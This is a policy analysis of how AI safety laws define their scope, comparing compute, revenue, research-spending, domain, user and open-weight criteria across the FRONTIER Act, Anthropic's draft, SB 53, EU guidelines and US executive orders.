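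A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, instead covers developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. CSIS thinks legislators were aiming at DeepSeek-R1, whose developer reportedly spent only $6 million on it, after a great deal of earlier experimentation. The yearly total covers a company that makes models cheaply after expensive research, but not one that copies the finished methods for $6 million and does little research of its own.

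### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for entity-based regulation, which would focus mainly on the developer itself. The law would apply directly to large developers, identified for example by how much they spend on AI research, and its duties would concern how the company behaves.

One argument for considering a developer's size is that a size criterion goes out of date more slowly than a threshold on one model's compute. Distillation and other methods can bring a capable model below a compute threshold, but they don't make its developer any smaller.

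Some dangers also arise before a developer has a finished model to classify. For example, a company-wide duty to run hacking tests on secure machines would have applied to OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, regardless of the total compute of the models involved.

Many safeguards also protect a whole company at once. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for developers to keep a security programme that covers model weights, training machines, partners' access and internal processes. A separate programme for each model would make little sense, because a thief who gets into the network may find all the models. Bank supervisors similarly look at a bank's overall position as well as its individual loans.

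A spending threshold can cover companies that aren't building dangerous models. A carmaker, for example, might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model. To exclude it, the law has to specify what kind of AI counts, and the simplest test is whether the company has trained a large general-purpose model. That test brings back the compute threshold, but the threshold now only has to identify the company, not every dangerous model it makes.

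Entity-based regulation also does nothing about small developers that reproduce a dangerous ability once doing so becomes cheap. At best, watching the leading companies gives officials time to prepare for this.

A third difficulty is that a company can change its legal structure more easily than it can hide a training run. A parent company could move its laboratory into a subsidiary or share the work with a partner. Supervisors who examine a whole company also need broad access and discretion, and companies will reasonably ask what limits those powers.

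The argument for entity-based regulation is strongest for security, internal use and incident reporting, which concern company conduct. It is weaker for pre-release testing, because someone still has to choose which models to test. The July version of SB 53 shows that a law can use compute to identify a company and then address its other models.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

House members first tried using revenue to limit which developers were covered. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, the House draft discussed earlier, applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI recounts that the draft came from months of negotiation between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

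Under the draft, a company could train a frontier model and have no duties until it sold something. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever. His company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion by the post's account and had published about 320 words on its website.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The post gives its tiers as follows:

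- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over a rolling 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- For a "very large" developer the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies are this large.

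The new bill seems to fix the loophole only in part. The post says the bill fixes it, because the lowest tier has no revenue condition and its duties begin on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. But the post's wording suggests that a large developer has to meet both financial conditions. If so, a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, where it has to report incidents but needs no safety framework or audit. Requiring only one of the conditions would close this gap, but a company with $50 million in revenue and little research would then need an audit too. A better change would keep both conditions but waive the revenue condition for developers whose spending exceeds some level.

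The tiers also weaken the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the organisations assessing the very large developers would have to alert the Secretary, again within 72 hours. Incident reports from everyone else would go to an Under Secretary who has no duty to pass them on. This saves small developers the cost of continuous assessment, but the government may hear late about the most dangerous small developers.

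The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws it would partly override. The post's author wants Congress to change the clause on revising the threshold so that officials could lower it instead of raising it. As the bill stands, a very large developer that got excellent results from 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside all three tiers.

### The scope of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's own draft, the AEGIS Act, would cover that developer. It joins a lower compute threshold to a stricter test of size. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the company's June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), and the head of its federal affairs team, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. In that framework, a covered developer must meet both of these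 conditions:

- It develops AI models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A company below both financial figures is therefore exempt, however much compute it uses. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the framework has no lower tier with lighter duties.

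A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. The report would have to summarise the dangerous abilities of all the models the developer offers customers, and of any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The framework therefore uses compute partly to identify a company whose other models then also come under the rules, as SB 53's July version did.

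Anthropic says its thresholds reflect its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It says this amount may fall, and a capability threshold may then make sense. The framework's section on scope gives no evidence for 10^25 in particular. McCandlish's disclosure is at least some evidence that 10^26 is too high.

Outside estimates support this. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. From this, CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The real number of companies is probably higher, since developers keep many compute totals secret, but a safety law that might miss Google and Anthropic has a scope problem.

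Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would add few companies if the size test stays. Based on Epoch AI's earlier list of models, it would have added at most ten at that time, and fewer if some fell below the size test's cutoff.

### Sacks's objection

In October 2025, before this draft existed, David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that harmed start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone in the industry.

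A year later Sacks applied the charge to a specific compute threshold, 10^25. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he added that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the compute of the leading models and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb.

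He is roughly right about the distance in compute. The leading models he has in mind used about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used about half that, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. But two models that far apart in compute can be much closer in ability. If Anthropic's strongest models are among the models below 10^26, part of the frontier is less than ten times above a threshold of 10^25.

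His claim about start-ups doesn't fit the framework's text. The table shows how three sets of rules apply to six invented companies. The research figures are yearly and stay the same over three years, and all revenue comes from AI except where noted.

| Company | Largest run | Revenue | AI research | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $20 million | $100 million | None | None | None |
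| Start-up with a very large run | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $300 million | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | None |
| Rich laboratory with no sales | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Efficient large laboratory | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $3 billion | None | None | Covered |
| Software company | 1.2 × 10^25 | $2 billion, of which $600 million from AI | $300 million | None | None | Covered |
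| Market leader | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Heavier duties | Highest tier | Covered |

Neither start-up has any duties under Anthropic's framework. The one with a very large training run would have duties under both rules that use 10^26, the threshold Sacks's argument supports. His complaint applies better to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it has no size test. Any developer above the bill's threshold would have to hand over code and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

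Sacks's argument is stronger with the word "eventually". As chip prices fall, almost any sizeable software company will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations. The compute threshold would then exclude very little, so the financial conditions would determine who is covered. If a company adds an AI assistant to all its subscriptions, much of its revenue might count as "AI-derived", a phrase the framework doesn't define.

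With size and spending criteria added, the software company in the table would still have to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, even though the model is far behind the leaders. That is probably a waste of its time, but the company isn't a start-up, and the cost of $2.5 million a year is about 0.4% of its AI revenue. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt it, but would also exempt the efficient large laboratory, which the law ought to cover. A more precise fix would be to let the company show with a quick test that its model is well behind, as the EU's rebuttal procedure does in principle.

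The framework is unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. A bank that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B could be said to "develop" a model above the threshold. Even on this reading, the framework wouldn't cover companies too small to meet the financial conditions, but it might cover a large company with plenty of AI revenue. The European Commission's one-third rule would resolve the ambiguity.

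The charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess. An exemption for small firms favours them over Anthropic, which is the reverse of what Sacks describes. Companies just above the financial thresholds are at a disadvantage because they pay the same fixed costs as the leaders out of much smaller budgets. A start-up with $100 million in AI revenue that grows fourfold a year would join them in about 14 months. The bill could soften this by giving companies a year's notice before the full duties begin.

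Small developers might escape oversight too easily. The start-up with a very large run must now report critical safety incidents to California. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, but the framework gives the start-up no federal duty to report. If the override extends to companies that the federal law leaves out, the start-up would not have to report its incidents to anyone. Cimino says that the draft favours state powers where it is ambiguous and that Anthropic plans to revise the language on state law. Requiring every developer above 10^26 to report incidents, as the FRONTIER Act does, would be a more reliable remedy.

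Other critics find the draft too weak, mostly for reasons other than scope. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it is weaker on balance, and objects most to how it treats state law and how hard it makes it to block a model. Neither bill is clearly broader in scope, because the draft covers more large developers but fewer small ones. Congress may pass neither bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another, which Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted.

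### Revenue, research spending and training cost

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Avoiding a revenue condition without misreporting is also expensive. A company that turned away $10 million of sales to stay below $500 million in revenue would lose more than the $2.5 million it saved.

But a revenue test can take effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales jump from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. Its most important model may be a year old by then. And a company that gives its models away, or hasn't started selling them, may have no AI revenue.

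SB 53 counts gross revenue from any source, so the oil company Aramco would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model earned nothing. Counting all revenue is sensible if the aim is to find companies that can afford the duties. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which is a better guide to the size of an AI business but can lead to disputes over which revenue qualifies. For example, there is no obvious rule for deciding what share of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI.

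A test based on **research spending** covers well-funded laboratories that have no sales, and it comes closer to measuring how much new ability a company is trying to create. The law must define spending carefully, though. Suppose a laboratory buys $900 million of chips for research, spreads the cost evenly over four years in its accounts, and spends another $300 million on staff and experiments. Its accounts show $525 million for the first year, but it has spent $1.2 billion, so whether a $1 billion test covers it depends on which figure counts. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by counting spending regardless of how a company accounts for it.

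The period over which spending is counted also matters. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, but not Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in a year. One that spends $1.5 billion in a single year and $100 million in each year after that meets Anthropic's threshold only once, while the longer period keeps it in scope for about three years. The longer period seems better for a safety law, since a model can still cause harm after its developer runs out of money.

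**Training cost** is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 1047 relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of that cost at market prices, so regulators could have checked the price but not always the amount of computing. Training cost is the weakest of the three measures of ability to pay because it reflects what a company has just spent, not what it has left. Michigan's test improves on it by adding up a year of computing costs, which makes it close to a measure of research spending.

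All three measures need a rule on affiliates. Without one, a parent company with $10 billion in revenue could avoid a revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. SB 53 prevents this by combining all companies under common control, direct or indirect. However, a cloud company that owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips may not legally control it. The definition in Anthropic's framework doesn't mention affiliates. A rule that covered affiliates' revenue would also need to cover their compute and research, or a group could train its model in a company separate from the one that earns its revenue.

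Adjusting for inflation is useful but makes little difference in this industry. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with California's consumer prices, and Anthropic's framework adjusts the $500 million, while SB 53 leaves it fixed. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years would buy what $372 million buys today. AI budgets change much faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company spending $100 million a year on compute grew its spending at Anthropic's pace, it would pass $1 billion a year in about 20 months.

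Whether lawmakers should raise the dollar figures to keep up with this growth depends on the purpose of the figures. If the purpose is to exempt firms that can't afford the duties, ordinary inflation is the right adjustment, because a company with $1 billion to spend on research can pay for an evaluator regardless of how many other companies can. If the purpose is to cover only the few largest developers, a fixed sum will stop doing so within a few years, and the law would do better to cover companies that spend at least, say, a tenth as much as the largest spender.

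## Adding domain, use and release criteria

Some models are dangerous because of their domain, use or release, which training compute and the developer's revenue don't measure. A small model may be able to redesign viruses, hospitals may use a mid-sized model to decide which patients to see first, and a developer can't take back a large model that anyone can download. A compute threshold low enough to cover the virus model would also cover hundreds of ordinary chatbots, and a revenue test would miss that model if a university had trained it.

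### A lower threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model can learn from them much as a chatbot learns from text, and researchers use such models to predict a protein's shape or design new proteins.

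The threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. Someone would still have to make the compounds, which is much harder than listing them. The order's lower threshold would not have applied to MegaSyn at any amount of compute, because MegaSyn designs small molecules and isn't trained on biological sequences.

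Soon after the order, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred sequence models and found one trained with more than 10^23 operations. The model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, is a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^23 operations. A US reporting requirement would have been difficult to apply to its Chinese developers.

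More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Successors to most of those models would have passed 10^23 within about a year if compute for sequence models had kept growing eight- to tenfold a year. But Villalobos and Atanasov later found, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, that this growth was rapid only from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. A threshold meant to give early warning may therefore capture few additional models for some time.

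### What "primarily" means, and who can check

The order didn't define "primarily". If the word means more than half of the training data, the order probably excluded Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, because most of its training data was text. The rest included large protein and gene databases.

Epoch AI points out that a much larger model could escape reporting through the same gap. Training with 10^25 operations typically uses around 10 trillion tokens, and the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At a rough guess of 300 tokens per sequence, these total 2.1 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of the training data. The developer could use 2 × 10^24 operations on biology, 20 times the biological threshold, without the model being "primarily" biological. The model would also be below 10^26 operations, so the developer would not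 have to report it.

A law could instead count only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total, but a very large model could then exceed the threshold even if biology made up a tiny share of its training data. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10^23 operations would process only 41 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Meta trained it on. Requiring both 10^23 operations on biological data and, say, a 5% share would cover the protein-reading model and leave out the very large one, though 5% is as arbitrary a cutoff as half.

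Whichever definition lawmakers choose, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that it may be technically difficult to verify how much biological data a developer used. Cloud records help to check total compute, but chip-hours don't show what kind of data the chips processed. An inspector would need the training data or detailed logs, which companies guard closely. Testing the finished model could reveal extensive biological knowledge, but not how much biological data the developer used to train it.

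Fine-tuning makes this harder. A developer might take a language model trained on text with 10^25 operations and train it on proteins with another 10^23. The protein training is only about 1% of the total compute, but it may be what makes the model dangerous.

### What newer counts of biological models show

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general language models. The largest biology-specific training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. Compute estimates exist for only a small part of the list and range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Many of the models have unusual designs, which makes their compute harder to estimate. A regulator would have to do a lot of work just to find out which models were above a threshold.

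A more serious problem is that Epoch AI doesn't think compute is the main constraint on biological models. Data availability and quality seem to matter more, and compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse. If so, the share of dangerous models, p(x), barely rises with compute in this field, and no compute threshold will separate dangerous models well from the rest. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 would mostly add university groups working on drugs and enzymes, since universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models.

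Compute also differs by type of model. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models, which generate sequences, use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict a protein's properties. A single threshold for all biology models would therefore cover the protein language models first, whether or not they were the more dangerous type.

A domain criterion might work better if it depended on the kind of data. Of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's count, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A rule for models trained on sequences from dangerous human viruses would probably at first cover a few dozen models instead of a thousand. It would also cover people designing vaccines and miss harmful models built from other data, so it would be better to use it to require a risk assessment than a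 permit. That requirement would change what developers do, because only 2.5% of the models in the count have a documented risk assessment.

### The European test of what a model produces

The European Commission also uses 10^23 operations, but to identify general-purpose models of any kind. Its guidelines of July 2025 therefore also require that the model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

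The Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong indicator of general-purpose capabilities, according to the law firm Freshfields. A developer also knows before training what kind of output a model will produce. The Commission's AI Office considered classifying models by benchmark results but thought benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

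The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the eight reference models that the Commission's experts examined, which used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. All eight exceed the draft threshold, but the final threshold excludes at least the one that used the least compute. That model had 3.8 billion parameters, the most of the eight, while the model that used the most compute had only 1 billion, so ranking these two by parameters instead of compute would reverse their order.

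Under the Commission's guidelines, a model below 10^23 operations can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and one above that threshold can fall outside the category if it does only a narrow job. The guidelines' example of a narrow model is one that generates text but can only transcribe speech. Dastra, a compliance software company, gives that model's compute as 10^24 operations. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds models for image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming. Many of these would fail the output test anyway, so the exception for narrow models matters mainly for those that produce language but can do little else, like the transcriber.

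Leaving out the transcription model does little harm, because the duties at this level mainly concern documentation and copyright. A business that buys a transcription tool already knows what it is for. The output test is harder to defend for biology.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives the example of ESM3-large, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations and available in the EU. That is ten times the compute the guidelines require, but the model doesn't generate text or speech in a human language, so the guidelines seem to exclude it. The table compares the European test with the American order's reporting rule, based only on the models' features and not on where or when their developers trained them.

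| Model | Training compute | Executive Order 14110 | EU general-purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10^23 | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| ESM3-large (proteins) | 10^24 | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Galactica-120B (mostly text) | Above 10^23 | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B (general) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, with systemic-risk duties |

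Both tests use a threshold of 10^23, but no model in the table falls under both. The American test was meant to identify models that posed a particular danger, whereas the European test is meant to identify versatile ones.

Hopkins suggests two ways to bring large biological models into the EU rules. The Commission could interpret "language" to include the language of proteins, since the guidelines never specify human language. This reading is strained, because the Commission treats language as a sign that a model can do many different things, and working with amino acid sequences is weak evidence of that. The Commission could also apply its exception for versatile models, because ESM3-large works with a protein's sequence, structure and function. That seems more plausible, though all of the model's tasks concern proteins.

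Neither change would do much by itself. ESM3-large was trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the systemic-risk duties, so its developer would have to document the model but not test whether it could help design a pathogen. Either change would matter mainly because it would let the Commission designate smaller models like this one as posing systemic risk, which it can do only if a model is general-purpose. Hopkins notes that the factors for designation already mention models that handle biological sequences.

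### Counting a model's users

A user-number test suits harms that grow with the number of people who rely on a model. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act includes one among the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only that factor, not the overall decision. The Commission also considers the number of individual users, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

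An invented example shows what we can learn from a model's number of users. Suppose a faulty update costs each user $100, and one user in a million would use the model for a serious attack if it could help with one.

| Users | Loss from the faulty update | Chance that at least one user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| 1 million | $100 million | 63% |
| 100 million | $10 billion | Almost 100% |

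The loss from the update grows in proportion to the number of users, so a user threshold is a natural way to find the models whose failures would cause large losses. It is much less useful against attacks, because by the time a model has a few million users, somebody dangerous almost certainly has access. The risk then depends on how much the model can help them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also points out that a model used only by the military creates different risks from one available to the public, regardless of how many users each has. It concludes that the context of use is usually too weak an indicator of risk to be the only criterion for defining a regulated model.

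The count also depends on how the law defines a user. If a software company builds a model into a product with 5 million customers, the model's developer may count that company as a single user. An open model that people download and run on their own machines may have no registered users. A law that relied on registered users would need a rule for counting the customers of other companies' products, and people who run downloaded models would still be hard to count.

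### Screening foreign customers of cloud companies

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a rule that Commerce proposed for cloud companies under Executive Order 14110. The rule depends on who trains a model and what the model might be used for. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

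This test is more precise than a compute threshold alone because it excludes American companies training the same model, as well as weather models, which presumably lack such capabilities. However, the cloud company would have to apply it, and all the company sees is how many chips a customer rents and for how long. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 at half its peak speed. No cloud company would overlook a run that large, but it couldn't easily tell whether the customer was training a model to break into computers or to predict how proteins fold.

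That is probably why the proposal left room for a compute threshold. With one, the cloud company could pick out large runs from its own records and ask those customers what they were doing. It would miss a customer who split a run among several cloud companies, or one who downloaded an open model and fine-tuned it for hacking, since fine-tuning takes very little compute. President Trump revoked the order, leaving the proposal's future uncertain.

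### Newsom's argument for looking at deployment

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he made a broader case against selecting models by compute. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards even to simple tasks if a large enough model performed them. Transformer quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

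Newsom is right about many ordinary harms. A very large model that drafts dinner invitations does less damage than a small one that wrongly refuses people welfare payments. The welfare agency is also better placed than the model's developer to check and correct the decisions. The EU AI Act separately bans some uses of AI, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly people, and regulates other high-risk uses. These rules apply whatever the model's training compute, so a legislature can regulate both uses and large models.

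The argument is weaker for the harms SB 1047 was about, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A model that drafts invitations may also be able to help with an attack, and its developer doesn't decide which one a user asks for. A list of high-risk settings, such as hospitals and courts, wouldn't cover a criminal using the model on their own laptop.

Use-based rules can also apply too late. Transformer replies to critics of compute thresholds that a model's number of users or demonstrated impact can be measured only after deployment. A model can cause harm before then if someone steals its weights, if the company gives it access to its own systems, or if an experimental version does damage during a test. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so it had no customers and no deployment for a regulator to classify.

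A broad definition of use can cover some of these cases. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market if its developer uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. A model that helps a bank decide on loans would count even if nobody outside the bank could use it. But a new model that a laboratory is still testing, or uses only for its own research, would apparently not count, and theft and loss of control may be most worrying for such models.

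Regulators can use the number of users to decide when a developer must monitor a model's effects on the public, but a duty to secure a training run has to apply before the model has any users. Officials can often wait for the first complaints before acting on harms like biased decisions, if someone can still correct or withdraw the model.

### Why open weights may call for a lower threshold

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters and other people have copies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements. Other people can train an open model further, and its developer can't monitor how they use it after release.

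The gap between the thresholds for open and closed models depends on how much others could improve an open model after its release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that the gains from current methods for improving a model after pre-training are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. If a law covers closed models above 10^25 operations and allows for a tenfold improvement in open ones, the open threshold would be 10^24. A regulator can require the developer of a closed model to test it again after each major update, so any margin for improvement only has to last until the next test. For an open model, the margin has to cover all later improvements by anyone, including those made with methods that haven't been invented yet.

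Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. In the earlier hypothetical cyberattack, removing them made the capability threshold a hundred times stricter. Some developers of biological models instead leave dangerous data out of training, as the developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 did with certain viral sequences. Epoch AI warns that someone with the weights can restore the missing capability by fine-tuning the model on that data.

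A lower threshold has drawbacks, though. Open models let small companies build products without paying for access, and let outside researchers look for faults that the developer missed. Requiring a permit at 10^24 could stop a lot of harmless releases. Requiring a short test before release would be much less restrictive, and the timing is sensible because release is the last point at which a regulator can prevent access.

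The EU reduces some duties for open models. The European Commission says that their developers may not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and that developers outside the EU may not need a representative there. To qualify, a model must have a free and open licence, and its weights and information about its design and use must be public. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

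These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. This makes sense because publishing a model already gives other businesses much of the information that documentation would provide, but doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, also exempted open models, but for a different reason. It was an export control meant to keep the most advanced American AI away from rivals. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

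The rule did not restrict open weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one, since there is little point in stopping a foreign company from buying a model when it can download a better one for free. The threshold for control therefore rose automatically as open models became more powerful.

The table compares this approach with a hypothetical safety rule that covers closed models above 10^25 operations and open models above 10^24. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that more compute makes a model more powerful and that the strongest open model at the start is Llama 3.1 405B.

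| Model | Export control like the Diffusion Rule | Invented safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 2 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Covered |
| Open, 3 × 10^26, about to be released | No restriction | Covered |
| The same closed model after that release | No restriction | Covered |
| Open, 3 × 10^24 | No restriction | Covered |
| Closed, 3 × 10^24 | No restriction | Not covered |

When a developer releases the large open model, the export control also stops applying to the closed one, because blocking its export no longer denies anyone much capability. A safety regulator would see the same release as a reason for more scrutiny, because millions of people can now use and modify a very capable model, and some of those people may be dangerous.

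Treating open models leniently could encourage companies to publish their weights, because a company that can't get a licence to export them to one foreign customer could still legally publish them to the whole world. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence, but the export control wouldn't restrict a developer that planned to publish anyway. The Diffusion Rule left it to other laws to address whether publishing was safe.

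A government could have both kinds of rule, because they apply at different times. It could require safety tests before an open release, at a lower threshold than for closed models, and then stop controlling exports of any model weaker than the one released. Strong open models from abroad would make both rules less effective. If a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, holding back an American one does very little for safety or for keeping an advantage over rivals.
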